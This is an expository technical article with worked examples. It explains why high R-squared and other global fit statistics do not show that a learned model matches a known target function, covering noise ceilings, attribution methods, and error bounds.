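# How well global fit statistics show that a model has learned a known target function

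## What a known target function is and what fit statistics measure

Training a machine learning model means adjusting it until its outputs come close to those in a set of examples. Usually nobody knows the rule that produced the examples. For instance, nobody can write down the function that turns a person's age, income and blood pressure into a chance of dying within five years. Sometimes, however, researchers choose the rule, generate examples from it and train a model on them. The chosen rule is then the *target function*, and the function that training produces is the *learned model*, whether it is a formula, an ensemble of decision trees or a neural network. Because the researchers have both functions, they can compare them at any input.

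In practice, most comparisons use a *global fit statistic*, a single number that summarises the learned model's error over a set of inputs. Common examples are R-squared, mean squared error and accuracy. Whether a good value shows that the model has learned the target function depends on what the statistic averages and over which inputs.

### Reasons to learn a function one already has

Researchers train models on known functions partly to test methods for finding patterns. It is hard to judge such a method when nobody knows what pattern the data contain, so developers plant one and see whether the method finds it. For example, *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) compares statistical tests for relationships between variables on known functions with a controlled amount of random noise. Researchers also train models to stand in for engineering simulations. A simulation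 is a known function in the sense that anyone with the program can run it, but each run takes a lot of computation, and a learned copy (a *surrogate model*) takes much less.

Researchers also use known functions to test explanation methods, which assign each input of a model an *attribution*, a number representing how much that input contributes to the output. For real data, the correct attributions are unknown. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore supplies artificial datasets with known distributions, for which researchers can calculate the correct values exactly. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated a drug response using real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of their expression levels plus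 noise. After training a model on this response, they could count how many of the 40 genes an explanation method ranked near the top.

Tests of this sort assume that the trained model works like the function that generated its labels. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the correct importance scores come from that function, while the explanations come from a model trained on the labels. If the scores and explanations differ, the explanation method may be at fault. But the model may also work differently from the function, in which case the explanation could be right about the model. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that nothing guarantees that a network will use the features the experimenters planted. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises the same objection and avoids the problem by pairing each synthetic dataset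 with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, ran one explanation method on both the true functions and models fitted to data from them. The method recovered the interactions between inputs exactly on the true functions. On the fitted models, its precision in identifying interacting pairs was 0.86 to 0.91, and some of that drop may well come from the models rather than the method.

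Many models that work differently can predict about equally well on the same data. Together they are called the *Rashomon set*. A good score shows that a learned model belongs to this set, but not whether it works like the target function.

Suppose, then, that a learned model scores an R-squared of 0.99. Readers may take the score as support for three quite different claims:

- The model predicts well, on average, on inputs similar to those in the test.
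- The model's output is close to the target's output at every input, rare ones included.
- The model uses its inputs as the target does, responding to the same variables, in the same direction and by the same amount.

A good fit score is direct evidence that a model predicts well on average. It does not show that the model is close to the target function at every input, since the model can be badly wrong on an input that hardly ever occurs. It also does not show that the model uses the variables the same way the target function does. If two variables always have the same value in the data, a model can use the wrong one without making any mistakes on that data.

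### The statistics, with five points worked out

Write $f$ for the target function and $g$ for the learned model. The *pointwise error* at an input $x$ is the difference $g(x) - f(x)$. Over $n$ test inputs, the mean squared error (MSE) is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of this, which brings the number back into the units of the output. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them. R-squared sets the mean squared error against the variance of the target's outputs:

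$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(f)}, \qquad \text{Var}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean output. A model that always predicts the mean has an MSE equal to the variance and so scores 0, while a perfect model scores 1. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, accordingly treat R-squared as a comparison between two models, the one under study and a null model that disregards the inputs. When outputs are categories instead of quantities, the usual statistic is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the learned model and the target give the same category.

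For example, the target $f(x) = 2x$ has outputs 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 at the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These outputs have mean 6 and variance 8. The table gives scores for three possible learned models. Accuracy is the share of inputs at which the model and the target agree on whether the output exceeds 5.

| Learned model | Predictions | MSE | RMSE | MAE | R-squared | Squared correlation | Accuracy |
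|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scattered errors | 3, 4, 5, 8, 11 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.925 | 0.935 | 0.8 |
| One large error | 2, 4, 6, 8, 7 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.845 | 1.0 |
| Wrong scale and offset | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 51 | 7.14 | 7 | −5.375 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The model with scattered errors misses by 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 3, so the MSE is 3/5 = 0.6 and R-squared is 1 − 0.6/8 = 0.925. The model with one large error has the same mean absolute error, but its MSE is three times as high because its single miss of 3 adds 9 to the sum of squares. It is still the more accurate of the two, because 7 and 10 are both above 5, while the other model's small miss from 6 to 5 changes an answer.

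The choice of statistic can decide which model looks better. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, note that the field has no consensus on which to use and argue for R-squared. Shalizi (2012), in *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed*, sees little reason to care about R-squared. Shalizi prefers mean squared error or another measure of loss for prediction, and holds that getting a function right is a different problem, which depends on whether the model has the wrong form. R-squared has no units, so it is convenient for comparing scores across outputs measured in metres and in dollars. But Shalizi's point about getting a function right seems correct, and it applies fully when the target function is known.

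Many people also use the name R-squared for the squared correlation, which is a different statistic. It equals the score a model would get if its predictions were first multiplied by the best possible constant and shifted by the best possible offset. The third model in the table predicts $0.5f(x) + 10$. Doubling its predictions and subtracting 20 gives $f(x)$ exactly, so its squared correlation is 1. Without that adjustment the predictions are useless, and one minus the error ratio is −5.375.

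The two definitions of R-squared coincide for a linear model with an intercept, fitted by least squares and scored on its own training data. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) explains that this happens because least squares leaves training errors that are uncorrelated with the predictions. That property fails on new cases, where the squared correlation generally overstates accuracy unless the predictions have the right scale. From here on, R-squared means one minus the error ratio.

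### How the test inputs change the score

Every statistic in the table is an average, so it depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which is called the *input distribution*. The model with one large error is exact everywhere except at $x = 5$, and its score changes with how common that input is, even though the target and the learned model stay the same. When all five inputs are equally common, it scores 0.775. If $x = 5$ makes up 1% of the test inputs and the other four share the rest equally, it scores 0.983. If $x = 5$ makes up 80%, it scores −0.44, worse than a constant guess.

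R-squared also depends on the spread of the outputs, so testing over a wider range can raise it even when the error is the same at every input. A model that always predicts 1 too much has an MSE of 1 on any set of inputs. On the inputs 1 to 5, the variance of the outputs is 8, so R-squared is 0.875. On the whole numbers from 1 to 50, the variance is 833 and R-squared is 0.9988.

*Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) splits an outcome into two uncorrelated components and shows that when one varies far more than the other, how well the model captures the smaller component has little effect on R-squared. For example, if the target is $10x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are independent with equal variance, a model that leaves out only $x_2$ still has an R-squared of 100/101, or about 0.99. That omission is acceptable if the aim is a low average error, but not if someone intends to change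 $x_2$.

The meaning of a fit statistic also depends on whether the test data are new. A program that memorises five training pairs and returns their mean output for any other input has an R-squared of 1 on those five pairs, although it has learned nothing that carries over to new inputs. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish the in-sample R-squared, which describes fit to the training data and lies between 0 and 1, from the out-of-sample R-squared, which has no lower limit. The out-of-sample value depends on the model, the number of training examples, and the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes.

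The gap can be large even when the learned model has exactly the right form. Tipton's formulas concern linear models fitted by least squares to data from a linear rule with noise. If the true rule accounts for 20% of the variance of the outcome, and the researcher has 100 observations and 10 input variables, with no observation unusually far from the rest, the expected out-of-sample R-squared is about 0.09. It falls 0.11 short because the coefficients have to be estimated from so few data. In Tipton's simulations, models with nearly as many variables as observations had out-of-sample R-squared values as low as −29.

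When the target function is known, researchers can generate unlimited new test data to check whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. But rare inputs are as rare in a new sample from the same distribution as they were in the training data, so researchers must deliberately choose inputs to test more of them.

### The noise ceiling

So far the comparison has been with the target's own outputs. Often, though, the recorded outputs (the *labels*) contain noise, either because they come from measurements or because the experimenters added some. Suppose each label is $y = f(x) + e$, where the noise $e$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$ and does not depend on $x$. Now let the learned model be perfect, so that $g = f$. Its error on each label is just the noise, and its MSE is $s^2$. The labels have variance $\text{Var}(f) + s^2$. Therefore

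$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\text{Var}(f) + s^2} = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f) + s^2}.$$

The *noise ceiling* is the score of the exact target function against noisy labels. In the five-point example, the target values have variance 8 and the noise has variance 2, so the ceiling is 0.8. The same function scores 1 against the target's own values.

The ceiling contains $\text{Var}(f)$, so it also changes with the range of the inputs. Clay Ford demonstrates this in the University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?*, using labels from the rule $2 + 1.2x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. A straight line fitted to 100 inputs between 1 and 10 had an R-squared of 0.94. When Ford narrowed the input range to between 1 and 2 and kept the noise the same, R-squared fell to 0.15, but the mean squared error was 0.647 in both cases.

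Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, derived the ceiling on a model's score for laboratory data, where the true function is unknown but repeated measurements give an estimate of the noise. They tested it on two known functions, one linear and one nonlinear. They generated noisy data 1,000 times, trained a model each time, and found that its scores were always below the ceiling or close to it. Some scores exceeded a lower ceiling that other researchers had proposed. The lower ceiling was based on the assumption that a repeat of the experiment is the best possible predictor, but a repeat adds noise that the exact function doesn't have.

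Li and colleagues then studied the temperatures at which 5,343 enzymes work best. The standard deviation was 7.84 °C for the noise and 16.32 °C for the recorded temperatures, which puts the ceiling at 0.77. Their best initial model reached 0.42. That score alone could reflect either a poor model or poor measurements, but comparing it with the ceiling showed that there was room for improvement. When they added the temperature at which each organism grows best, on the smaller set of enzymes with that information, the score rose to 0.56, against a ceiling of 0.79.

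Brain researchers also divide a model's score by an estimated ceiling before comparing models, a practice that *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) surveys. For R-squared and independent noise, this division recovers the score against the target itself. The model with scattered errors has an MSE of 0.6 against the target. On fresh labels with a noise variance of 2, its expected MSE is 2.6, the variance of the labels is 10, and R-squared is about 0.74. Dividing 0.74 by the ceiling of 0.8 gives 0.925, the model's R-squared against the target. Both scores are correct, so anyone reading a score on synthetic data needs to know whether it compares the model with the noisy labels or with the target.

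### Where the errors fall

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets to warn against trusting summary numbers without a graph. Each has eleven points, and all four have the same means, best-fitting line ($y = 3 + 0.5x$) and R-squared (0.67), to two decimal places or better. In the first, the points scatter around a straight line. In the second, they follow a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a straight line, and one outlier pulls the fitted line away from them. In the fourth, ten points have the same $x$, and the slope depends entirely on the one remaining point, which is far from the others.

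Even a higher score doesn't show that a model has learned the target function. Ford fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic rule and got a score of 0.85. The pattern of errors from input to input distinguishes such cases, but averaging removes it. Someone who needs assurance about every input has to look at the largest pointwise error instead.

### Gradients and Shapley values

Pointwise errors concern outputs. To find out whether a learned model uses its inputs as the target does, researchers compare attributions, and there are several ways to compute them. Take the function

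$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_1x_2$$

at the input (2, 4), where its value is 6 + 8 = 14.

The *gradient* is the set of slopes of the function with respect to each input, with the other input held fixed. The slope in $x_1$ is $3 + x_2 = 7$ and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 therefore raises the output by 0.07. A gradient describes the effect of small changes near one point, and it is little help in explaining how the function produced the value of 14.

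*Shapley values* divide up the whole value. They come from game theory, where they share out a joint payoff among players, and they require a baseline, a reference input to compare with. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time:

- If $x_1$ goes first, the output rises from 0 to $f(2, 0) = 6$, and switching $x_2$ then adds 8.
- If $x_2$ goes first, the output stays at $f(0, 4) = 0$, and switching $x_1$ then adds 14.

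The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all orders. Here $x_1$ gets (6 + 14)/2 = 10 and $x_2$ gets (8 + 0)/2 = 4, which together make 14. For $d$ inputs the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the others their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

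*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that, for a linear function with independent inputs and the average input as baseline, the attribution for input $i$ is $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its difference from its mean. Chen and colleagues use the example $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1) with means of zero, where the attributions are 1, 2 and 3.

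*Attribution misalignment* is a difference between the learned model's attributions and the target's, in sign, size or rank. For example, a model trained on data from $3x_1 + x_1x_2$ might learn $7x_1$. At (2, 4) both functions return 14, so the model's pointwise error there is zero. But its gradient there is (7, 0) instead of the target's (7, 2), and its Shapley values are 14 and 0 instead of 10 and 4.

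Such a comparison is meaningful only if both functions go through the same procedure. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the target's own Shapley values at (2, 4) from 10 and 4 to 5.5 and 4.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a more extreme example with the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each input receives one half, and from (1, 0), $x_2$ receives all the credit. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions. Attributions can serve as a test if the method has a property they call implementation invariance, which means that two functions that agree at every possible input receive identical attributions. With such a method, if the procedure is the same and the calculation is exact, a difference in attributions proves that the functions differ at some input.

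The inputs on which the model and the target differ may lie outside the data. The calculation above used the value of $f(2, 0)$, but if $x_2$ is always twice $x_1$ in the training examples, the input (2, 0) never occurs in them. A learned model can then match the target on every example and still receive different Shapley values. One remedy is to fill in the missing inputs with values that are plausible given the known ones. Chen and colleagues call the results observational Shapley values, as opposed to interventional Shapley values, which break the link between inputs.

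The observational method, however, can give credit to inputs that a model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The method still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with the variables in the model. They conclude that the choice between the observational and interventional methods depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data. The interventional method is better for checking whether a learned model uses the same inputs as its target, because it assigns exactly zero to any input that a function does not use.

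## Three hand-built functions that score 0.98 or more and are still wrong

It is easy to build a learned model that has an R-squared close to 1 and is still wrong in a way that matters. In the three examples below, the target function's outputs have variance 1, so R-squared is 1 minus the mean squared error, and an error of 1 equals one standard deviation of those outputs.

| Example | Target | Learned model | R-squared | Fault |
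|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | $x_1$ | $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ is 0.99 | 0.98 | Depends on the wrong variable |
| Rare large error | any $f$ | $f$, plus 10 on one input in 100,000 | 0.999 | Ten standard deviations off at some inputs |
| Ripple | $x$ | $x + 0.04\sin(50x)$ | 0.9992 | Slope has the wrong sign at a third of inputs |

None of these models came from training. They show what a high score permits, and trained models can go wrong in similar ways.

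### A model that uses the wrong input

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The target is $x_1$ and the model outputs $x_2$. The mean squared error is the average of $(x_2 - x_1)^2$, which is $1 + 1 - 2r$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - (2 - 2r) = 2r - 1.$$

The target function is $x_1$ and the model is $x_2$. When the two inputs have correlation $r = 0.99$, the model scores 0.98, but its gradient is (0, 1) at every input, while the target's is (1, 0). At the input (1, 1) both functions return 1, but interventional Shapley values, with the average input as baseline, attribute the target's output entirely to $x_1$ and the model's entirely to $x_2$.

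R-squared falls as the correlation weakens, to 0.8 at $r = 0.9$ and to 0 at $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0$ it is −1, because the model's outputs vary as much as the target's but are uncorrelated with them. The model also fails when someone changes $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone, because the target changes but the model's output doesn't.

Observational Shapley values, which fill in a missing input using the known one, are nearly the same for the target and the model. If $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1$ is unknown, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.99. For the target at (1, 1), $x_1$ therefore contributes 1 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second. Its attribution is the average, 0.505, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.495. For the model, the two attributions are swapped. Chen and colleagues observed this splitting of credit between correlated inputs in their simulations. The claim that every attribution is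 wrong therefore holds for gradients and interventional values, but the observational values are off by only 0.01.

Least squares would not produce such a model from noise-free data, because at $r = 0.99$ the two inputs still differ enough to identify $x_1$ exactly. But with 100 observations and noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for uncorrelated inputs, so a fit could easily give $x_2$ most of the weight. The training method also affects how the weight is divided. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, a form of linear regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. The related elastic net spreads the weight among them.

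Partial mistakes lower R-squared even less. The model $(1 - w)x_1 + wx_2$ has an R-squared of $1 - 2w^2(1 - r)$, so weighting the two inputs equally gives 0.995 at $r = 0.99$. At the same $r$, even $3x_1 - 2x_2$ scores 0.92, although its first coefficient is three times too large and its second should be zero.

Some common measures of feature importance are poor at detecting this fault. Leave-one-out measures, for example, remove a feature, retrain the model and record how much the error grows. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) tests them on an outcome equal to $5x_1$ plus noise, with a second input, $x_2$, that is correlated with $x_1$ but has no effect. At a correlation of 0.2, every method in the comparison identified $x_1$ as the important feature. At 0.8, the leave-one-out importance of $x_1$ shrank because a retrained model can use $x_2$ instead. The best linear substitute leaves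 an extra error of $25(1 - r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation, which is 24 at $r = 0.2$ and 9 at $r = 0.8$.

Another approach is to shuffle one input's values across the test set. Shuffling $x_2$ removes its correlation with $x_1$, and the wrong-input model's score drops from 0.98 to −1. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) objects to shuffling correlated inputs because many of the shuffled points lie far from the training data, where random forests approximate the data-generating function poorly. This is a serious objection when the aim is to learn about the data, but when the target is known, researchers can compute the right answer at the shuffled points. Errors there are worth finding if anyone will use the model on such inputs.

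*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffles. It proves that, under an assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, the shuffled points follow the same distribution as the original data. It also reports a large improvement in identifying the variables that generated the outcome. But a shuffle that preserves the joint distribution also preserves the wrong-input model's score of 0.98. It therefore gives $x_2$ an importance of zero, which is correct for the target but not for the model, since $x_2$ is the only input the model uses.

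### A large error on rare inputs

Suppose the model equals the target except on a share $p$ of inputs, where it is too high by $M$ standard deviations. Each of those inputs adds $M^2$ to the sum of squared errors, so the mean squared error is $pM^2$. With $M = 10$ and $p$ = 1/100,000, the mean squared error is 100/100,000 = 0.001, and R-squared is 0.999.

An error of any size has little effect on the score if it is rare enough. An error of 1 on one input in 1,000 lowers the score by the same 0.001 as an error of 100 on one input in 10 million. A test set of a few thousand inputs will usually contain none of the inputs affected by the rarer error, and the model will then score exactly 1.

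As in the five-point example, the score falls if the affected inputs become more common. If their share becomes 1,000 times as large and the target's variance stays at 1, R-squared is 0.

Neural networks also make errors of this kind, though usually less extreme ones. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 values of the function $\log(\sin(50x) + 2) + \sin(5x)$. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, and its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times larger. They also ran 8,640 experiments in which one network learned from the outputs of another. In one of the worst cases, with 100 training samples, the largest error was about seven times the root mean squared error. The network that supplied the outputs had narrow spikes between the sample points, and the learned network was smooth and missed them. The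 spikes here are in the target rather than the model, but the effect on the score is the same.

### A ripple with the wrong slope

In the last example, the target is $x$, again normally distributed with variance 1, and the model is $x + 0.04\sin(50x)$. The error is never larger than 0.04. Since the square of a sine averages one half over a cycle, the mean squared error is 0.0016/2 = 0.0008 and R-squared is 0.9992.

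The model's slope is

$$g'(x) = 1 + 0.04 \times 50\cos(50x) = 1 + 2\cos(50x),$$

which runs from −1 to 3, while the target's slope is always 1. It is negative wherever $\cos(50x)$ is below −1/2, which is a third of each cycle. At about a third of inputs, then, the gradient indicates that raising $x$ slightly will lower the output.

At high frequencies, a general ripple $A\sin(\omega x)$ lowers R-squared by about $A^2/2$ and produces slope errors of up to $A\omega$. Raising the frequency therefore makes the slope worse without lowering the score. A ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 2,000 has the same maximum slope error as the one above, 2, and scores 0.9999995.

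Over longer distances the model's output changes by nearly the right amount. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ it rises by 0.99, against the target's 1. With $x = 0$ as baseline, the model's Shapley value at any input is within 0.04 of the correct one. The ripple matters when someone relies on the slope. A program that searches for a higher output by taking very small uphill steps would stop at the top of the nearest ripple, less than 0.13 from where it started, although the target keeps rising.

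*Accurate Differential Operators for Hybrid Neural Fields* (Chetan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports ripples in trained networks. A neural field is a network that takes a position in space and returns a quantity such as the distance to an object's surface. A hybrid neural field combines a network with a fine grid of learned features, which can represent small details but also leaves faint high-frequency noise. When Chetan and colleagues trained one on the distance to a circle, the distances were accurate but the gradients were very noisy. Graphics programs use these gradients to work out which way a surface faces, so the noise makes the rendered object look grainy.

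Chetan and colleagues' remedy is to sample the network at points around the input of interest, fit a straight line or plane to the outputs and use its slope. This cut gradient errors by a factor of four. It would also work on the ripple model. With many sample points, normally distributed around the input with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted slope is within 0.00001 of 1. But that is the slope of a smoothed version of the model, and software that differentiates the original will still get the wrong sign a third of the time. For this reason, Chetan and colleagues also offer a way to retrain the network to match the smoothed gradients.

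### What a high score guarantees

A high R-squared does limit how common large errors can be. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs have an error of at least $t$. Those inputs alone contribute at least $qt^2$ to the mean squared error, so $q$ cannot exceed the mean squared error divided by $t^2$. This is an instance of Markov's inequality. In terms of R-squared,

$$\text{share of inputs with } |g(x) - f(x)| \ge t \;\le\; \frac{(1 - R^2)\,\text{Var}(f)}{t^2}.$$

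With an R-squared of 0.999 and a target variance of 1, at most 0.001/1 = 0.1% of inputs can have an error of one standard deviation or more. For errors of 0.1 or more, the limit is 0.001/0.01 = 10%. For errors of 0.03 or more, the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no information.

A score of 0.999 guarantees less than many readers would expect. It allows up to 10% of inputs to have an error of 0.1 or more, whereas only about 0.16% would if the errors were normally distributed. R-squared doesn't measure the shape of the error distribution, and the bound can't be tightened without knowing that shape. The model with the rare large error reaches the bound exactly at $t = 10$, where the limit is one input in 100,000. To guarantee an error below 0.1 on all but one input in a million, R-squared would have to be at least 0.99999999.

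A similar argument limits the error under some changes in the input distribution. If no kind of input becomes more than $k$ times as common, the mean squared error grows by at most a factor of $k$. For example, a mean squared error of 0.001 stays at or below 0.01 if no input becomes more than ten times as common. This limit helps little with the wrong-input model, because inputs such as (1, −1), which are almost impossible at a correlation of 0.99, become ordinary when the correlation falls to 0.

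### From average error to the error at each input

A bound on the error at every input requires further assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the error can change. An error $e(x) = g(x) - f(x)$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if the difference between its values at any two inputs is at most $L$ times the distance between them. A large error at one input then implies fairly large errors nearby, and these raise the average.

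To see how much, take inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 3.46, on which the target $f(x) = x$ has variance 1. Suppose the error reaches a size $E$ somewhere. At a distance $s$ it is still at least $E - Ls$, and the interval has room on at least one side for it to fall to zero, provided $E$ is not too large relative to $L$. Therefore

$$\text{MSE} \ge \frac{1}{3.46}\int_0^{E/L}(E - Ls)^2\,ds = \frac{E^3}{10.4\,L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \le (10.4\,L \times \text{MSE})^{1/3}.$$

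With an R-squared of 0.999, the largest possible error is 0.22 when $L = 1$ and 0.47 when $L = 10$. An error of 10 could still lower R-squared as little as the one in the rare-error example does, but away from the ends of the interval its sides would need a slope of about 190,000.

In one dimension, a limit on the average squared slope of the error is enough. *Lipschitz bounds for nonuniformly elliptic integral functionals in the plane* (2024) gives a short proof for errors that average zero. Such an error must cross zero somewhere, and it can get far from zero only by being steep where it is already large.

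With more inputs the guarantee weakens quickly, because a spike can be narrow in every direction and take up very little volume. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) proves a general version for boxes in any number of dimensions. When the average error is small and $L$ is fixed, the bound on the largest error is proportional to the root mean squared error raised to the power $2/(d + 2)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Halving the bound requires reducing the root mean squared error by a factor of 2.8 with one input and 64 with ten.

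The error cannot be steeper than the target's steepest slope plus the model's, so that sum can serve as $L$. The target's steepest slope can be calculated because the target is known. For the model's, Berner and colleagues derive a limit from the size of the network's weights. If the squared weights in each layer sum to at most $c^2$, a network with $D$ layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c^D$. For $c = 2$ and seven layers, this limit is 128, though the true value may be far lower.

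The other assumption is that the inputs cover the domain. The wrong-input model shows that a Lipschitz bound is not sufficient without this assumption. Its error, $x_2 - x_1$, is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.41, but has size 2 at (1, −1). At a correlation of 0.99, inputs near (1, −1) are about $10^{43}$ times rarer than inputs near (1, 1), so they have no practical effect on the average.

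Coverage can also bound the error directly, without using an average. If every point of the domain lies within a distance $h$ of some test input, the error anywhere is at most the largest error in the test plus $Lh$. Suppose the domain is a cube with sides of length 1, $L$ is 1, and $Lh$ must be at most 0.01. A regular grid then needs 50 points for one input variable, about 5,000 for two and about $10^{22}$ for ten.

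Berner and colleagues prove that the same obstacle applies to learning. They divide the cube into more cells than there are samples, so some cells contain no sample. A target with a small bump in an empty cell gives the same data as a target without it, so any learning method must get at least one of the two wrong. They show that networks with *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can form such bumps. A method would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe to guarantee an error below 1/1024 at every point for every such network with 15 inputs, seven layers, a width of up to 45 and weights no larger than 2. The number of samples needed for a small average squared error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

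This worst-case result shows that every method fails on some target in the class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are as hard. Still, the result explains why a good average can be easy to achieve even when a guarantee for every input is infeasible.

### From outputs to slopes

The ripple model satisfies both conditions. Its error has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and its inputs are dense wherever they are common, and its outputs are close to the target's. To keep its slope close to the target's as well, we have to limit the second derivative $e''$, which measures how sharply the error bends.

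Consider an error on the whole line that fades to zero in both directions, and write $\lVert e \rVert^2$ for the integral of $e^2$. Integration by parts gives

$$\lVert e' \rVert^2 = \int e'\,e'\,dx = \bigl[e\,e'\bigr]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int e\,e''\,dx = -\int e\,e''\,dx.$$

The term in brackets is zero because the error vanishes at both ends. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is at most the product of the two norms, so

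$$\lVert e' \rVert^2 \le \lVert e \rVert\,\lVert e'' \rVert.$$

A small error in the outputs thus implies a small error in the slopes if the second derivative of the error is not too large. For example, if the error has a root mean square of 0.032, as at an R-squared of 0.999, and its second derivative has a root mean square of 1, then the slope error has a root mean square of at most 0.18.

Ripples are the worst case for this inequality. The ripple model's error does not fade away, but the same inequality holds for averages over whole cycles because the boundary terms cancel. The mean squares of the error, its slope and its second derivative are 0.0008, 2 and 5,000. The square root of 0.0008 × 5,000 is exactly 2, so the mean square of the slope is as large as the inequality allows.

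Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, prove the inequality for any number of inputs and show that an error comes close to equality only when nearly all of it lies near a single frequency. To measure how close trained models come, they fitted 120 equations from physics with three kinds of model: standard neural networks, the same networks after further optimisation, and a design of their own. In 356 of the 360 fits, the gradient error was within a factor of two of the largest value the inequality allows. They attribute this to training capturing the target down to some level of detail and leaving an error concentrated near that scale. If so, the ripple is a realistic example of the error that remains after training, although its frequency and height will differ between models.

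Improving a model's fit to the outputs does little to improve its gradients if the model also becomes more curved. The standard networks had at least 10% more curvature than the target on 25 of the 120 equations, and in one case more than three times as much. Because the target is known, researchers can check for excess curvature by comparing the model's second derivatives with the target's.

On a bounded domain the inequality needs a correction. The error $0.1x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 has a second derivative of zero and a slope of 0.1, which the formula above would rule out. Ibata and colleagues accordingly found a few fits slightly above the limit. *Schauder-type estimates and applications* (2025) uses an elementary bound that holds at every point of an interval $[a, b]$:

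$$\sup|e'| \le \frac{2}{b - a}\sup|e| + (b - a)\sup|e''|,$$

where sup denotes the largest value on the interval. The first term allows for a steady tilt. For $0.1x$ it equals 0.2, comfortably above the actual slope.

### Where the data have no mass

If R-squared is exactly 1 over the whole input distribution, not just a sample, then the mean squared error is zero and the model equals the target except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. The model could still be wrong by any amount at a single value of a continuous input. But if both functions are continuous, an error at one point extends to a small region around it, so the functions must agree at any point where every such region has positive probability.

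Continuity and smoothness do not limit a model's error in regions where the data have zero probability. Suppose the correlation in the wrong-input example is exactly 1, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Then $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ all have an R-squared of 1. So does $x_1 + 1000(x_1 - x_2)$, which is off by 2,000 at (1, −1). The data do not determine the gradient even at inputs that do occur. They fix only the sum of the two slopes, which must be 1. The slopes of $x_1 + 1000(x_1 - x_2)$, for example, are 1,001 and −1,000.

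Training does not necessarily set the undetermined slopes to zero. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks whose training data all lie on a flat subspace, as they do when one input always equals another. It proves that the trained network is likely to have a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace, and that the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. A small step off the subspace can therefore change the output a lot. This happens because ordinary gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only in directions along the subspace and leaves their random starting values in the other directions.

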